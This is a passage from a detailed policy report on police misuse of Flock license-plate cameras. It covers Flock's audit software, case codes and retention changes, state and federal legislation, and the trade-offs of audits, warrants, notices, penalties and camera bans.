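The department has since added weekly reviews by supervisors, who compare the case number for each flagged search with the police report behind it and record what they did. These reviews should catch searches that cite a drug investigation that doesn't exist.

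Other departments found less alarming conduct. The police department in Fayetteville, Georgia, fired three employees after it tested the new feature and found that they had searched for their own plates or those of relatives or acquaintances. In *3 Fayetteville Police Officers Fired for Misusing the Flock Camera System* (2026), the department declined to speculate about why. The Savannah Police Department fired four officers and two civilian employees, and found that one officer had let staff from another agency use its system. It credited its own oversight as well as Flock's tool.

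The tool's contribution is less clear in some of the other Georgia cases. Croft (2026), in *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations*, reports that DeKalb County's police suspended eight employees after an audit. In its statement, the department refers to "regular audits" and doesn't credit the software. Attributing every arrest since April to Audit Assistance would therefore overstate its effect.

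### What the rise in cases means

When a department installs a better detector and finds more misuse, the simplest explanation is that the misuse was already there. The dates of many of the searches support this. A former officer in Polk County, Georgia, was arrested in the summer of 2026 over searches from 2024 and 2025. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Former 911 Director in Paulding County for Misuse* (2026) describes another arrest that August over searches from the same two years. Arrests rose sharply that summer, but the searches themselves may have followed a quite different pattern.

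Press coverage also led departments to look for misuse. The sheriff in Franklin County, Ohio, ordered a review because of reports of misuse elsewhere, and the review found suspicious searches by a deputy, according to WYSU's *Franklin County Sheriff's Office investigating potential misuse of Flock cameras by deputy* (2026). The monitoring tool and the publicity came within a few months of each other, so national totals don't show the effect of each separately.

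State law also affects how many cases become public. Georgia is one of at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a crime, so an alert there can lead to an arrest. In a state without such a law, the same alert might lead to a suspension that the public never hears about. Georgia's long list of cases therefore doesn't show that its officers behave worse than officers elsewhere.

The cases show that ordinary supervision had missed serious misuse in several departments, but not how much misuse the software still misses. In September 2026, prosecutors were pursuing a case against a deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, involving 300 searches for a woman he allegedly wanted to date. Reporters had noticed the pattern in the department's audit data, according to the Institute for Justice. The case is evidence that the software missed misuse only if the sheriff's office had turned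 it on.

A fall in cases would be just as hard to interpret, because officers who know that software is checking their searches may either stop misusing the system or learn to search in ways that don't trigger an alert.

### Earlier filters and menus

Audit Assistance reviews searches after officers have run them, but Flock had already tried to stop forbidden searches before they ran. In June 2025 it introduced a keyword filter to block searches that state law prohibits, such as those related to abortion in Illinois. The next month it applied the filter across California, blocking words connected with immigration and reproductive healthcare. Flock told police there that if an officer entered a blocked word, the system did not search the California agency's data.

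The filter could check only what the officer typed. Officers soon found that the system accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason, according to the ACLU (2026). A keyword filter can still prevent honest mistakes, since an officer in another state may not know that Illinois forbids a search, but it does little to stop someone who breaks the rule deliberately.

In December 2025 Flock made officers choose at least one type of offense from a menu before every search. According to *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025), the menu is based on the categories in the FBI's national crime statistics, and an officer who picks "Other" has to type a reason. Otherwise, typing a reason is optional unless the agency requires it.

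Menus make logs easier to sort and compare, and they prevent entries that consist only of dots. But the ACLU objects that a menu also gives officers a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, whether or not the one they pick is true. In the Shively case, for example, the officer's stated reason was an acceptable offense, and only the number of searches revealed the misuse.

### What Flock changed in August 2026

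On August 13, 2026, nine days after the Post published its investigation of stalking by police, Flock announced a larger set of changes. The table shows how binding each change is and its status in early December.

| Change | Status | Date set by Flock | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Mandatory for every user | Start of August 2026 | In force |
| Audit Assistance | Mandatory for police | End of 2026 | Deadline still ahead |
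| Case codes | Mandatory for police searches, with an emergency bypass | End of 2026 | Deadline still ahead |
| Automatic lockouts | Triggered by Flock's criteria | None | No confirmed start |
| Offense filters for outside searches | Optional for each agency | None | No confirmed start |
| Seven-day retention | Default for new customers, advice to existing ones | August 13, 2026 | In force as a default |
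| Evidence Mode, which keeps selected data for longer | Free for agencies that adopt seven days | "Coming weeks" | No confirmed start |

Accounts conflict on whether Flock had committed to the lockouts. Langley wrote that Flock "will institute" them, while the Post reported the same day that the company was still considering them. In a version of his post dated November 11, he still described both the lockouts and Evidence Mode as future changes. He also wrote that cities can "now" limit outside searches by type of offense, but *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) described that change as still to come.

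Case codes had been optional since July 2025. Making them compulsory will end the blank fields that have frustrated auditors, and the system will flag any search that uses the emergency bypass. But an officer can still enter the number of an unrelated case.

Offense filters depend on officers' honesty in the same way. A city could let other departments search its cameras for stolen cars and violent crime but not for immigration enforcement. An officer who chooses a false offense would still be able to search them.

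The seven-day retention period does not apply to existing customers unless they decide to change their current periods, and an agency can store data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. Langley justified the change by saying that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. That figure excludes searches for a full plate number, which an officer tracking someone he knows would normally use.

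A shorter period would stop an officer from reconstructing months of a woman's movements in one search, but it would do much less to stop an officer who looks her up every day, as the Shively officer allegedly did.

The ACLU called the shorter period potentially "a step in the right direction" but said its value depends on Evidence Mode. If the feature preserves only the results that matter to a case, most people's records will be deleted after a week. But if it preserves everything a search covers, a few nationwide searches could keep enormous amounts of data indefinitely. Langley describes it as preserving "specific ALPR data", which suggests the narrower version.

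EFF considers the new default the most important change, because Flock has sometimes charged customers for keeping data longer. In *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), EFF expects officers to find the offense filters and stronger audits easier to get around than the default. It also argues that the audits address a problem Flock created by building a system that tracks every car. EFF wants police to get a warrant before they search a car's past movements, so that a judge reviews the reason first. Flock says it can't require warrants, and its supporters argue that the delay would hurt urgent investigations.

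### Nobody has measured how well the tool works

The ACLU's most important objection is that no independent body has evaluated Audit Assistance. Flock points out that departments identified more misuse after it introduced the tool. The ACLU replies that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project, which studies police technology, welcomed the new requirements but told the Post that departments shouldn't let the software replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

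Langley responds that the cases prove the system is doing its job. "It's that Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post, adding that he wanted to find all of them. He has a point, since several of those officers might otherwise still be searching, but this doesn't answer the ACLU's question about officers the system missed.

Flock could allow an evaluation without making its alert criteria public. It gave Bishop Fox, the firm that tested its security, all of its source code under contract, and it could give an evaluator the criteria on similar terms.

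Counting arrests can't settle the matter, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose that 0.5% of Flock's 140,000 active users misuse the system in a given month, and that the software flags 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who misuse the system | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Other users | 1,393 | 137,907 | 139,300 |
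| Total | 1,813 | 138,187 | 140,000 |

Only 23% of the alerts would be correct, even though the software wrongly flags just one honest user in 100. Honest users outnumber the others by 199 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. If only 0.1% of users misused the system, the software would produce 84 correct alerts and about 1,399 false ones, so only 6% would be correct.

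Such a tool could still be very useful. A flagged user would be about 46 times as likely as the average user to be misusing the system, and 1,813 alerts a month is only about one for every four agencies. But if the software wrongly flagged 1% of users every day, it would produce nearly 42,000 false alerts in 30 days, or about six per agency. Supervisors who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing alerts unread.

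The public could not tell from the 420 correct alerts whether the tool was good or bad, because it could have flagged 95% of 442 misusers or 5% of 8,400.

Human audits have produced many false alarms. In early 2024, Lexington, Kentucky, found that 12 users had given too little detail about their searches (City of Lexington, 2024). Reviewers checked related searches and dispatch records and concluded that all the searches were legitimate. Milwaukee's police audit for April 2026 listed 24 "outlier uses", some of which involved a homicide suspect, a drug trafficking suspect and the abduction of a five-year-old, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*. Detectives on an urgent case may search for one plate repeatedly and at night, as a stalker would.

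False alarms will matter more if Flock introduces lockouts. An unnecessary alert takes up a few minutes of a supervisor's time, but a lockout could stop a detective in the middle of a search for a missing child. If every alert in the illustration led to a lockout, 1,393 honest users would lose access until an administrator reviewed their searches. Flock could avoid most of these lockouts by locking users out only in the most extreme cases, but it would then stop fewer dishonest users.

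### What a fair test would need

An evaluator would first have to define misuse. An officer who looks up his own car has broken the rules in most departments, but a tool that mainly catches such searches is much less useful than one that catches officers who stalk people. The evaluator should report results separately for each kind of misuse.

The evaluator would then need to check people the software did not flag. Reviewers could compare a random sample of users' searches with case files, and learn only afterward which users the software had flagged. This would show how many misusers the software misses and how often it flags honest officers. The sample would have to be large, because in the illustration about one unflagged user in 494 is misusing the system. Reviewers would need to examine nearly 10,000 unflagged users to find 20 misusers.

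Random audits by police departments could supply part of that sample. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, recommends such audits in Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, arguing that officers behave better when they know somebody reads the logs. He also wants supervisors to check the stated reasons for searches against case records.

An easier test would be to run the software on old logs that contain known cases, such as those in Braselton and Indianapolis, to see whether it would have caught them and how soon. The results would probably overstate how well the tool works, because the cases that reporters and victims discover tend to involve officers who searched hundreds of times.

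Outsiders can do little to evaluate automatic monitoring because police release only some of their search logs. An evaluator would need complete logs from Flock or the police departments, and a record of every alert, including those that supervisors dismissed.

Flock could measure whether the tool deters misuse by switching it on for agencies in random order and having the same reviewers check searches at agencies with and without it. About 4,700 agencies still lacked the tool in mid-August, more than enough for such a trial. Once the tool is compulsory everywhere, no agencies without it will be left for comparison.

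## Legal and technical requirements and the failures each addresses

No federal statute governs how American police use plate readers, so most binding rules come from the states. New York University's Policing Project counted 13 states that require police departments to audit officers' searches and at least eight that make misuse a crime, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By mid-May 2026, lawmakers in 35 states had proposed nearly 100 bills on plate readers that year.

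At least nine bills were pending in Congress in November, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein in License Plate Cameras* (2026). Two are named after Flock but cover every company's cameras. Senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would regulate plate readers. The Ban Flock Act, from Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the federal government from using them and deny federal funding to states that do. Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, reported that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for votes before the new Congress.

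The table matches each requirement with failures described in earlier sections, plus one highway search in Oklahoma. The matches hold only if agencies follow the requirements, which they often haven't.

| Requirement | Route it closes | Failure it addresses | Failure it misses | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Break-ins | Condor cameras open to the internet | Officers using their own logins | California, in general terms; the EU from December 2027 |
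| Multi-factor authentication | Stolen logins | Police passwords in malware data | The Indianapolis officer who searched under a colleague's login | Flock's own rule since August 2026 |
| Limits on sharing | Excluded agencies | Houston's searches of Auburn's data | San Francisco's 299 searches on others' behalf | California, Illinois and Virginia, among others |
| Short retention | All four, in part | A month of downloadable playground video | Daily searches in Shively | Virginia (21 days), New Hampshire (three minutes) |
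| Case codes | Private searches | Searches labeled as tests in Joplin | Searches that cite an unrelated case | Flock's own rule from the end of 2026 |
| Independent audits | Private searches, excluded agencies | Ten months of daily searches in Indianapolis | The five alleged searches in Menasha | 13 states require audits of some kind |
| Notice to people searched | Private searches | About 600 searches in Braselton | Strangers watching open cameras | None of the laws covered here |
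| Criminal penalties | Private searches | The sheriff in Idaho | Wrong sharing settings | At least eight states |
| A warrant | Private searches, excluded agencies | The highway search in Oklahoma | Thieves with a stolen login | One federal ruling that doesn't bind other courts |
| A ban | All four | Any misuse of the removed cameras | The same car in the next town | Some cities; Florida's state highways |

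### Security standards and multi-factor authentication

California law requires operators of license plate readers to "maintain reasonable security procedures and practices". This requirement is broad enough to cover an open camera or an outdated operating system, but it lets each agency decide what is reasonable. Four years after the law took effect, the State Auditor found that three agencies had never turned on the multi-factor authentication (MFA) their supplier offered.

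Hawley's bill is more specific and would require encryption, but that might not be enough. The camera that hackers stole in September 2026 had an unprotected key stored beside its encrypted video, so Flock could have met a simple encryption rule and still failed to protect the footage. A better rule would also forbid companies from storing the key next to the data.

For MFA, the main legal argument comes from trade law. In their 2025 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that Flock was probably breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act by leaving MFA optional. Section 5 prohibits unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

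- It causes consumers substantial injury, or is likely to.
- They can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The last two conditions are fairly easy to argue. Drivers can't avoid the cameras or choose how police log in, and MFA costs little. Injury is harder to prove because nobody has shown that a thief used a stolen Flock password to follow someone. But the law also covers practices likely to cause injury, and the lawmakers could point to the 35 stolen passwords.

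Senator Wyden's office cites four companies that the FTC pursued for failing to require MFA: Uber, Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud. Blackbaud is the closest match to Flock because it sold software to charities and schools, and many of the people whose data it lost were their donors. Drivers have a similarly indirect relationship with Flock. But all four cases settled, so no court ruled on the argument, and in each case someone had actually taken data.

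Flock has required MFA since August 2026, which addresses much of the complaint. An FTC order could still be useful because it would bar the company from dropping the requirement later. The lawmakers also wanted phishing-resistant MFA, a stronger kind that Flock had not built into its product at the time.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts more of the burden on manufacturers. It covers most products with digital parts sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 11, 2027, they will also have to sell new products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make the default settings secure and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. These rules would address the debug access and unsupported software that Jon Gaines found in Flock's devices, but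 they don't apply to cameras sold only in the United States.

The EU's AI Act doesn't list ordinary plate readers as high-risk systems, but it does list many facial recognition systems and some police tools that profile people. The listed systems will need activity logs, human oversight and protection against attacks, so a plate-reader company that added face searches would take on many more obligations. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since February 2025, the Act has also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions.

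### Limits on sharing

California's SB 34, passed in 2015, forbids public agencies to share plate data "except to another public agency, and only as otherwise permitted by law". The law doesn't specify whether a Texas police department counts as a public agency. In October 2023 the state's attorney general said in a bulletin that the term covers only California's state and local agencies. Two years later he sued the city of El Cajon for refusing to stop sharing data with federal and out-of-state agencies, according to Secure Justice.

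The attorney general's reading of the law carries weight, but it is an interpretation, and the State Auditor did not call such sharing illegal in 2020. Secure Justice, however, calls the law unambiguous. A court could settle the question in the El Cajon case. EFF has also sued to stop California police from sharing data outside the state.

SB 34 did little by itself to stop out-of-state searches. While it was in force, agencies outside California searched Auburn's and Rohnert Park's data hundreds of thousands of times. Most of that access ended when Flock removed the nationwide option for California customers in 2025. A sharing rule works much better when the software enforces it, though the software can misidentify an agency's state, as it did in Redwood City's case.

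Virginia's 2025 law is stricter than California's in several ways. It limits police use to listed purposes, such as criminal investigations, missing people and stolen vehicles, and generally keeps the data within the state unless a court orders otherwise. Illinois forbids searches for certain purposes, including immigration enforcement and abortion. Neither Virginia's law nor Illinois's physically prevents an officer with access from running a search on behalf of someone without access, as the analysts in San Francisco did.

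Sharing limits can also hinder legitimate investigations. A kidnapper or car thief can cross a state line in minutes, and a department that can't search the next state's cameras may lose track of the suspect. A state could reduce this problem by allowing sharing for a short list of serious crimes, but it would then depend on officers to state the crime honestly.

Lawmakers are also trying to keep the data away from businesses. Hawley's bill would stop plate-reader companies and local governments from selling the data to private third parties or sharing it with them. An Ohio bill would make it a crime to sell or share the data for commercial use.

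### What a city can put in its contract

A city can set its own conditions in its contract with the vendor, but many have accepted terms that favor Flock. Secure Justice graded seven agreements from its study of northern California on six recurring problems:

- Flock may share local data with third parties at its own discretion.
- Flock gets a perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide license to local data.
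- Flock may reuse "aggregate" data for its own business.
- Limits on liability protect Flock and not the community.
- Vague definitions allow Flock to reclassify local data.
- Flock may change the platform without the city's approval.

Elk Grove and Placer County earned a B, Napa a C and Lakeport a D. Fort Bragg, Oroville and Rocklin got an F, with high risk in every category. Auburn produced no contract, and Grass Valley and Rohnert Park produced only parts of theirs.

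The contracts' grades don't match how the data was used. Federal and out-of-state agencies made 16.7% of the outside searches in Elk Grove, which had one of the best contracts, but only 0.85% in Rocklin, which had one of the worst. Seven contracts are too few to show a pattern, but the difference suggests that a city's sharing settings mattered more than the wording of its contract.

The contract matters more after something goes wrong. In Mountain View and Ventura County, officials blamed Flock or couldn't rule out that it was responsible. If the contract strictly limits Flock's liability, a city in that position would have trouble recovering its costs. A perpetual license could also let Flock keep using some data after the city cancels.

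### Deleting data sooner

Storing less data makes every route to misuse less damaging. The table shows how many detections a system would hold at any time for a car that passes four cameras a day.

| Retention period | Who uses or proposes it | Stored detections of one car |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire law, unless the plate triggers an alert | Usually none |
| 48 hours | The ACLU; a New York bill | 8 |
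| 7 days | Flock's default since August 2026 | 28 |
| 10 days | Hawley's bill | 40 |
| 21 days | Virginia law | 84 |
| 30 days | Flock's earlier default | 120 |
| 3 years | New Jersey | 4,380 |

The New Jersey retention period comes from Kent State NewsLab's *State lawmakers propose guardrails*. The New York Civil Liberties Union helped write New York's 48-hour bill. The bill would let police keep data longer than 48 hours as evidence or under a warrant, and would limit searches to purposes such as investigating felonies and finding stolen vehicles or missing people.

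Even eight detections can reveal where someone sleeps and works. Short retention periods are therefore best at hiding occasional activities, such as a visit to a clinic three weeks ago.

Police object that they often don't know which car matters until long after a crime. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a California bill with a 60-day limit in 2025, mentioning cold cases in particular. The State Auditor's figures support that argument for Los Angeles, where police often searched for old images, but much less for the three other agencies. The figures don't show how many cases police solved only because they still had old data.

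Limits on how long detections are kept don't remove outdated alerts from hot lists. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped a woman at gunpoint because a Milwaukee police employee had not removed an outdated alert for her car, according to Watford (2026). Requiring every alert to expire unless someone renews it would help prevent such stops.

### Case codes and a supervisor's approval

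Flock will require case codes from police by the end of 2026. The change should have a large effect in places like Joplin, Missouri. A local group there found that less than 3% of police searches were linked to a criminal case, and that 85% had a one-word justification such as "suspicious" or "drugs", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Jay Stanley of the ACLU wants every search to require a case number. He said this would make it harder for officers to lie and easier for well-run departments to catch them. But some legitimate searches begin before a case number exists, for example when a parent has just reported a missing child, so Flock plans an emergency bypass.

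Hawley's bill goes further by requiring written approval before a search. The officer in Shively, Kentucky, would have had to convince someone that each of his searches, about 12 a day, was part of a drug investigation. The rule would not have helped in Braselton, where the officer was the police chief.

Approving searches would perhaps take less time than police fear. The nationwide log that EFF's Dave Maass described had 11.4 million searches in six months, or about 62,000 a day. If these were spread evenly over Flock's 7,000 police agencies, each agency would run about nine a day. At two minutes per approval, a typical supervisor would spend 18 minutes a day on them. The true total is higher because one log doesn't contain every local search, and large departments would need much more time.

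Departments can also give fewer people access. ABC News reported that an IT employee with administrative access at the University of Georgia ran 85 unauthorized searches, some about a hit-and-run involving his wife. He wasn't authorized to investigate crimes on his own, so he had no need for an account that could search for cars.

### Independent audits and open logs

An audit requirement can achieve little without enforcement. In California, none of the four agencies that the State Auditor examined in 2020 had followed the state's requirement.

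A 2026 bill, SB 1013, would have addressed this by having California's Department of Justice audit a random selection of agencies every year. It would also have tightened control of employee access and limited data retention, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated license plate recognition systems* (2026). The bill failed, as did every other attempt since 2022 to update the state's rules, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*.

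The California State Sheriffs' Association opposed SB 1013. Its legislative director, Cory Salzillo, said the bill would have made the data less useful for solving crimes, finding missing people and clearing the innocent, Monterey County Weekly reported. That objection makes more sense against retention limits than against audits, which don't stop anyone from searching. The bill's author plans to try again in 2027, according to *Automated License Plate Recognition Reform* from Senator Cervantes's office.

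Audits take work. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85 of them, about one in nine, for a closer look. Some of the flagged searches turned out to concern homicides, stolen cars and arrest warrants.

Some proposed laws would make outside checks harder. The January 2026 version of Washington State's SB 6002 required agencies to keep access records for five years but closed them to the public, except as anonymized research data, according to SlashGear's *This US State Wants To Put A Leash On License Plate Camera*. Hawley's bill would shield drivers' data from public records requests. Depending on its wording, it could also hide the plate numbers that residents of Joplin used to expose a local officer.

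EFF accepts that raw plate data can endanger people but opposes closing the records completely. One compromise would be to replace each plate in a released log with its own random code, used every time that plate appears. Readers could then see that an officer had searched for one car 500 times, but not whose car it was. Victims could no longer look up their own plates, though, so they would need another way to find out that they had been searched for.

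### Telling people that police searched for them

Notifying people that police searched for them would help victims like the Braselton chief's former girlfriend, who asked for a restraining order without access to the search log that could have supported her request. It could also expose an officer who makes only a few searches and types a plausible reason, because the person he searched for may recognize his name.

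American law already requires similar notice for wiretaps. Investigators generally have to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after it ends, though a judge can postpone the notice. A plate-reader law could allow the same delay so that suspects don't learn of an ongoing investigation.

The number of searches makes it difficult to notify people that police have searched for their cars. At 11.4 million searches in six months, police would have to send about 23 million notices a year, or fewer if they combined searches for the same car. The notices would also go to the registered owner, who may not be the driver. If an abusive husband owns his wife's car, a notice could tell him that police had been looking into her disappearance.

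A website where owners could check their own plates after a delay would cost less and avoid unwanted letters. It would be an official, more complete version of Have I Been Flocked. But it would have to verify who is asking, or stalkers could use it too. It would also help only people who already suspect something.

### Criminal penalties

Georgia treats misuse of plate-reader data as a misdemeanor "of a high and aggravated nature", which can bring up to a year in jail. Virginia's 2025 law makes it a misdemeanor to deliberately search the data for a forbidden purpose or to share it illegally.

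Idaho had no such law when its attorney general, Raúl Labrador, considered the case of a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car. The sheriff said he was testing the system's reliability. Labrador brought no charges, saying his office couldn't prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and that misuse of plate readers wasn't a "standalone crime". He is working with legislators to change that. With a specific offense, prosecutors would not have had to prove stalking, but they would still have had to disprove the sheriff's explanation.

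Prosecutors in other states have used broader laws, including computer crime and stalking laws in Kansas and Florida. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts for allegedly running at least 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew, according to the Institute for Justice. The police department then disabled all its Flock cameras.

A penalty deters only people who expect to be caught. The Georgia officers whom Audit Assistance exposed had searched under their own logins in a state where misuse was already a crime. Penalties are also a poor remedy for accidental data sharing, since the administrator who left a setting on may have meant no harm.

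Civil lawsuits can hold agencies liable as well as officers. SB 34 lets people harmed by a violation sue, with minimum damages of $2,500. Watford reported that a bipartisan group in Pennsylvania planned a bill with civil penalties and a similar right to sue. These rights do little to help people who never find out that someone searched for them.

### A warrant

The Institute for Justice argues that plate-reader systems give every officer access to private information about people's movements, so some officers will predictably abuse it. It wants police to get a judge's approval before they search. The firm has sued over the cameras in San Jose and Norfolk, and it backed a Colorado bill that failed in April 2026 (Institute for Justice, 2026).

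EFF also calls for a warrant requirement in Schwartz and Cao (2026), *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California are suing San Jose on behalf of two community groups. They argue that the city's police violate the state constitution by searching stored plate data more than 100,000 times a year without warrants.

The constitutional argument depends on how much the cameras reveal together. Anyone may watch a car pass on a public road, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's past location records, because they expose so much of a person's life. In 2020, the highest court in Massachusetts applied similar reasoning to plate readers. It decided that four cameras on two bridges recorded too little to require a warrant, but that a large enough network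 might require one.

A federal judge in Oklahoma has ruled that a deputy's warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional. In May 2026, the Tulsa County deputy began following an SUV, apparently only because it had a California plate, and looked it up in Flock. He stopped the driver, supposedly for changing lanes without a signal, and kept checking the car's movements while he questioned her about her trip. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Judge Sara Hill threw out the Flock evidence and everything the deputy found in the car.

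Hill called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and several similar cases are pending. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to Constantin's *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (2026).

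Requiring a warrant would check the stated purpose of a search better than any menu or case code. A judge would be unlikely to approve a search for an ex-wife, a pupil's home address or "any red vehicle" near a protest. In the Texas abortion case, deputies would have struggled to show evidence of a crime, because the district attorney had advised them that state law did not allow a charge. They might still have searched without a warrant by arguing that the woman was in danger.

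The main objection to requiring warrants is that they take time. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that police usually need plate information quickly and that warrants could delay their response to active threats. Existing law already lets police act without a warrant in many emergencies, which can include kidnappings. The objection is stronger for ordinary crimes, such as a burglary an hour ago in which a witness remembers half the plate.

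The number of searches is another problem. San Jose's 100,000 searches a year come to about 274 a day. If a judge spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 46 hours of judges' time every day. The city's police would have to search much less often, which supporters of the rule would probably welcome.

A warrant requirement also needs a way to stop officers who ignore it. Flock says it isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant". If the software only required users to enter a warrant number, a dishonest officer or a thief with a stolen login could make one up. To prevent this, the courts would have to supply numbers that the system could check.

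### How much the cameras help police

The case against strict limits depends on how many crimes the cameras help solve. Flock says its system supported more than a million criminal investigations in 2025. Police have many convincing examples, and some supporters of regulation agree that the cameras are useful. Indiana state senator Blake Doriot, who voted for a plate-reader law that the governor signed in February 2026, told Kent State NewsLab that the technology had "helped catch some very bad people".

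Examples don't show how many of those people police would have caught anyway. Flock has tried to answer that with a study, in which it claims that its cameras are "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime" in the United States. Flock employees did the research, and two academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He found police departments' information too varied and incomplete for any meaningful statistical analysis.

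An independent test would compare similar places with and without cameras. Cynthia Lum and colleagues did this in a 2011 randomized trial in two Virginia jurisdictions and found no drop in crime where officers patrolled with plate readers. They tested a few readers on police cars, so their result is weak evidence about a network of 120,000 fixed cameras. They also studied whether the readers prevented crime, not whether they helped solve it.

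When policymakers choose between requirements, the number of crimes each would leave unsolved matters more than the total number solved. A mandatory audit would probably leave very few more cases unsolved, while a 48-hour retention period could leave many more. Departments could measure the effect of a retention limit by recording how old the useful detection was in each case they solved.

### Bans and cancelled contracts

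EFF thinks no set of safeguards, even perfect protection against hackers and stalkers, can make mass plate reading acceptable, because it objects to the collection itself. Schwartz and Alajaji (2026), in *EFF’s State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*, call the networks "an inherently dangerous infrastructure". While the cameras remain, EFF wants states to require warrants and set deadlines for deleting data. Chad Marlow of the ACLU also told Smalley that only a ban would fully protect people.

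In August 2026, Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and Florida ordered all plate readers removed from land beside state highways within 30 days. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) points out that Texas cities and counties can still buy the cameras with other money. Florida's order doesn't cover city streets, county roads, driveways or parking lots.

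Many cities have acted on their own. Watford, citing the campaign group DeFlock, reported in August that more than 50 agencies or communities had cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras since the start of 2026. By early September, about three localities a day were halting contracts, according to one measure that Alajaji and Schwartz cite. Hamid (2025) reports in *Local Communities Are Winning Against ALPR Surveillance* that local campaigns had already succeeded in Austin, Texas; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Eugene, Oregon.

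A couple of communities put the use of AI camera networks on the ballot in November 2026, as Lipton (2026) describes in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*. The Arizona State Senate's *Strike everything amendment to H.B. 2917* (2026) would make local voters' approval a condition of using such networks.

A city that removes its cameras protects people from misuse of those cameras, but its residents' cars still appear in the database whenever they pass a camera elsewhere. Businesses and homeowners' associations in the city may keep their own cameras. Officials may not know where all the cameras are. Smalley reported that officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, found 14 Flock cameras for which they had never issued permits.

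Some police departments have left Flock and signed with another plate-reader company. That may not make residents any safer, since Motorola's cameras have also leaked plate data and its system gave border agents access to an Illinois town's records. Rules that cover every vendor, like those in the two federal bills, would avoid this problem.

Flock's workforce has shrunk sharply during the backlash. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company had around 1,600 employees before voluntary departures in October 2026. According to a notice to Georgia officials, it had 1,409 when it cut 391 more jobs on December 2, which would leave about 1,020.

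Primack links Flock Safety's troubles to police misuse and cancelled contracts. The company's leaders called the past year their most challenging but didn't specifically blame misuse for the cuts, and ABC News attributed them to slower-than-expected growth. Both explanations may be right, since cancelled contracts slow growth. Flock says in *An Important Update on Our Team* that it will focus on drones, responsible plate reading and community safety. It has promised to release a new product against misuse within weeks but hasn't said how it will work.
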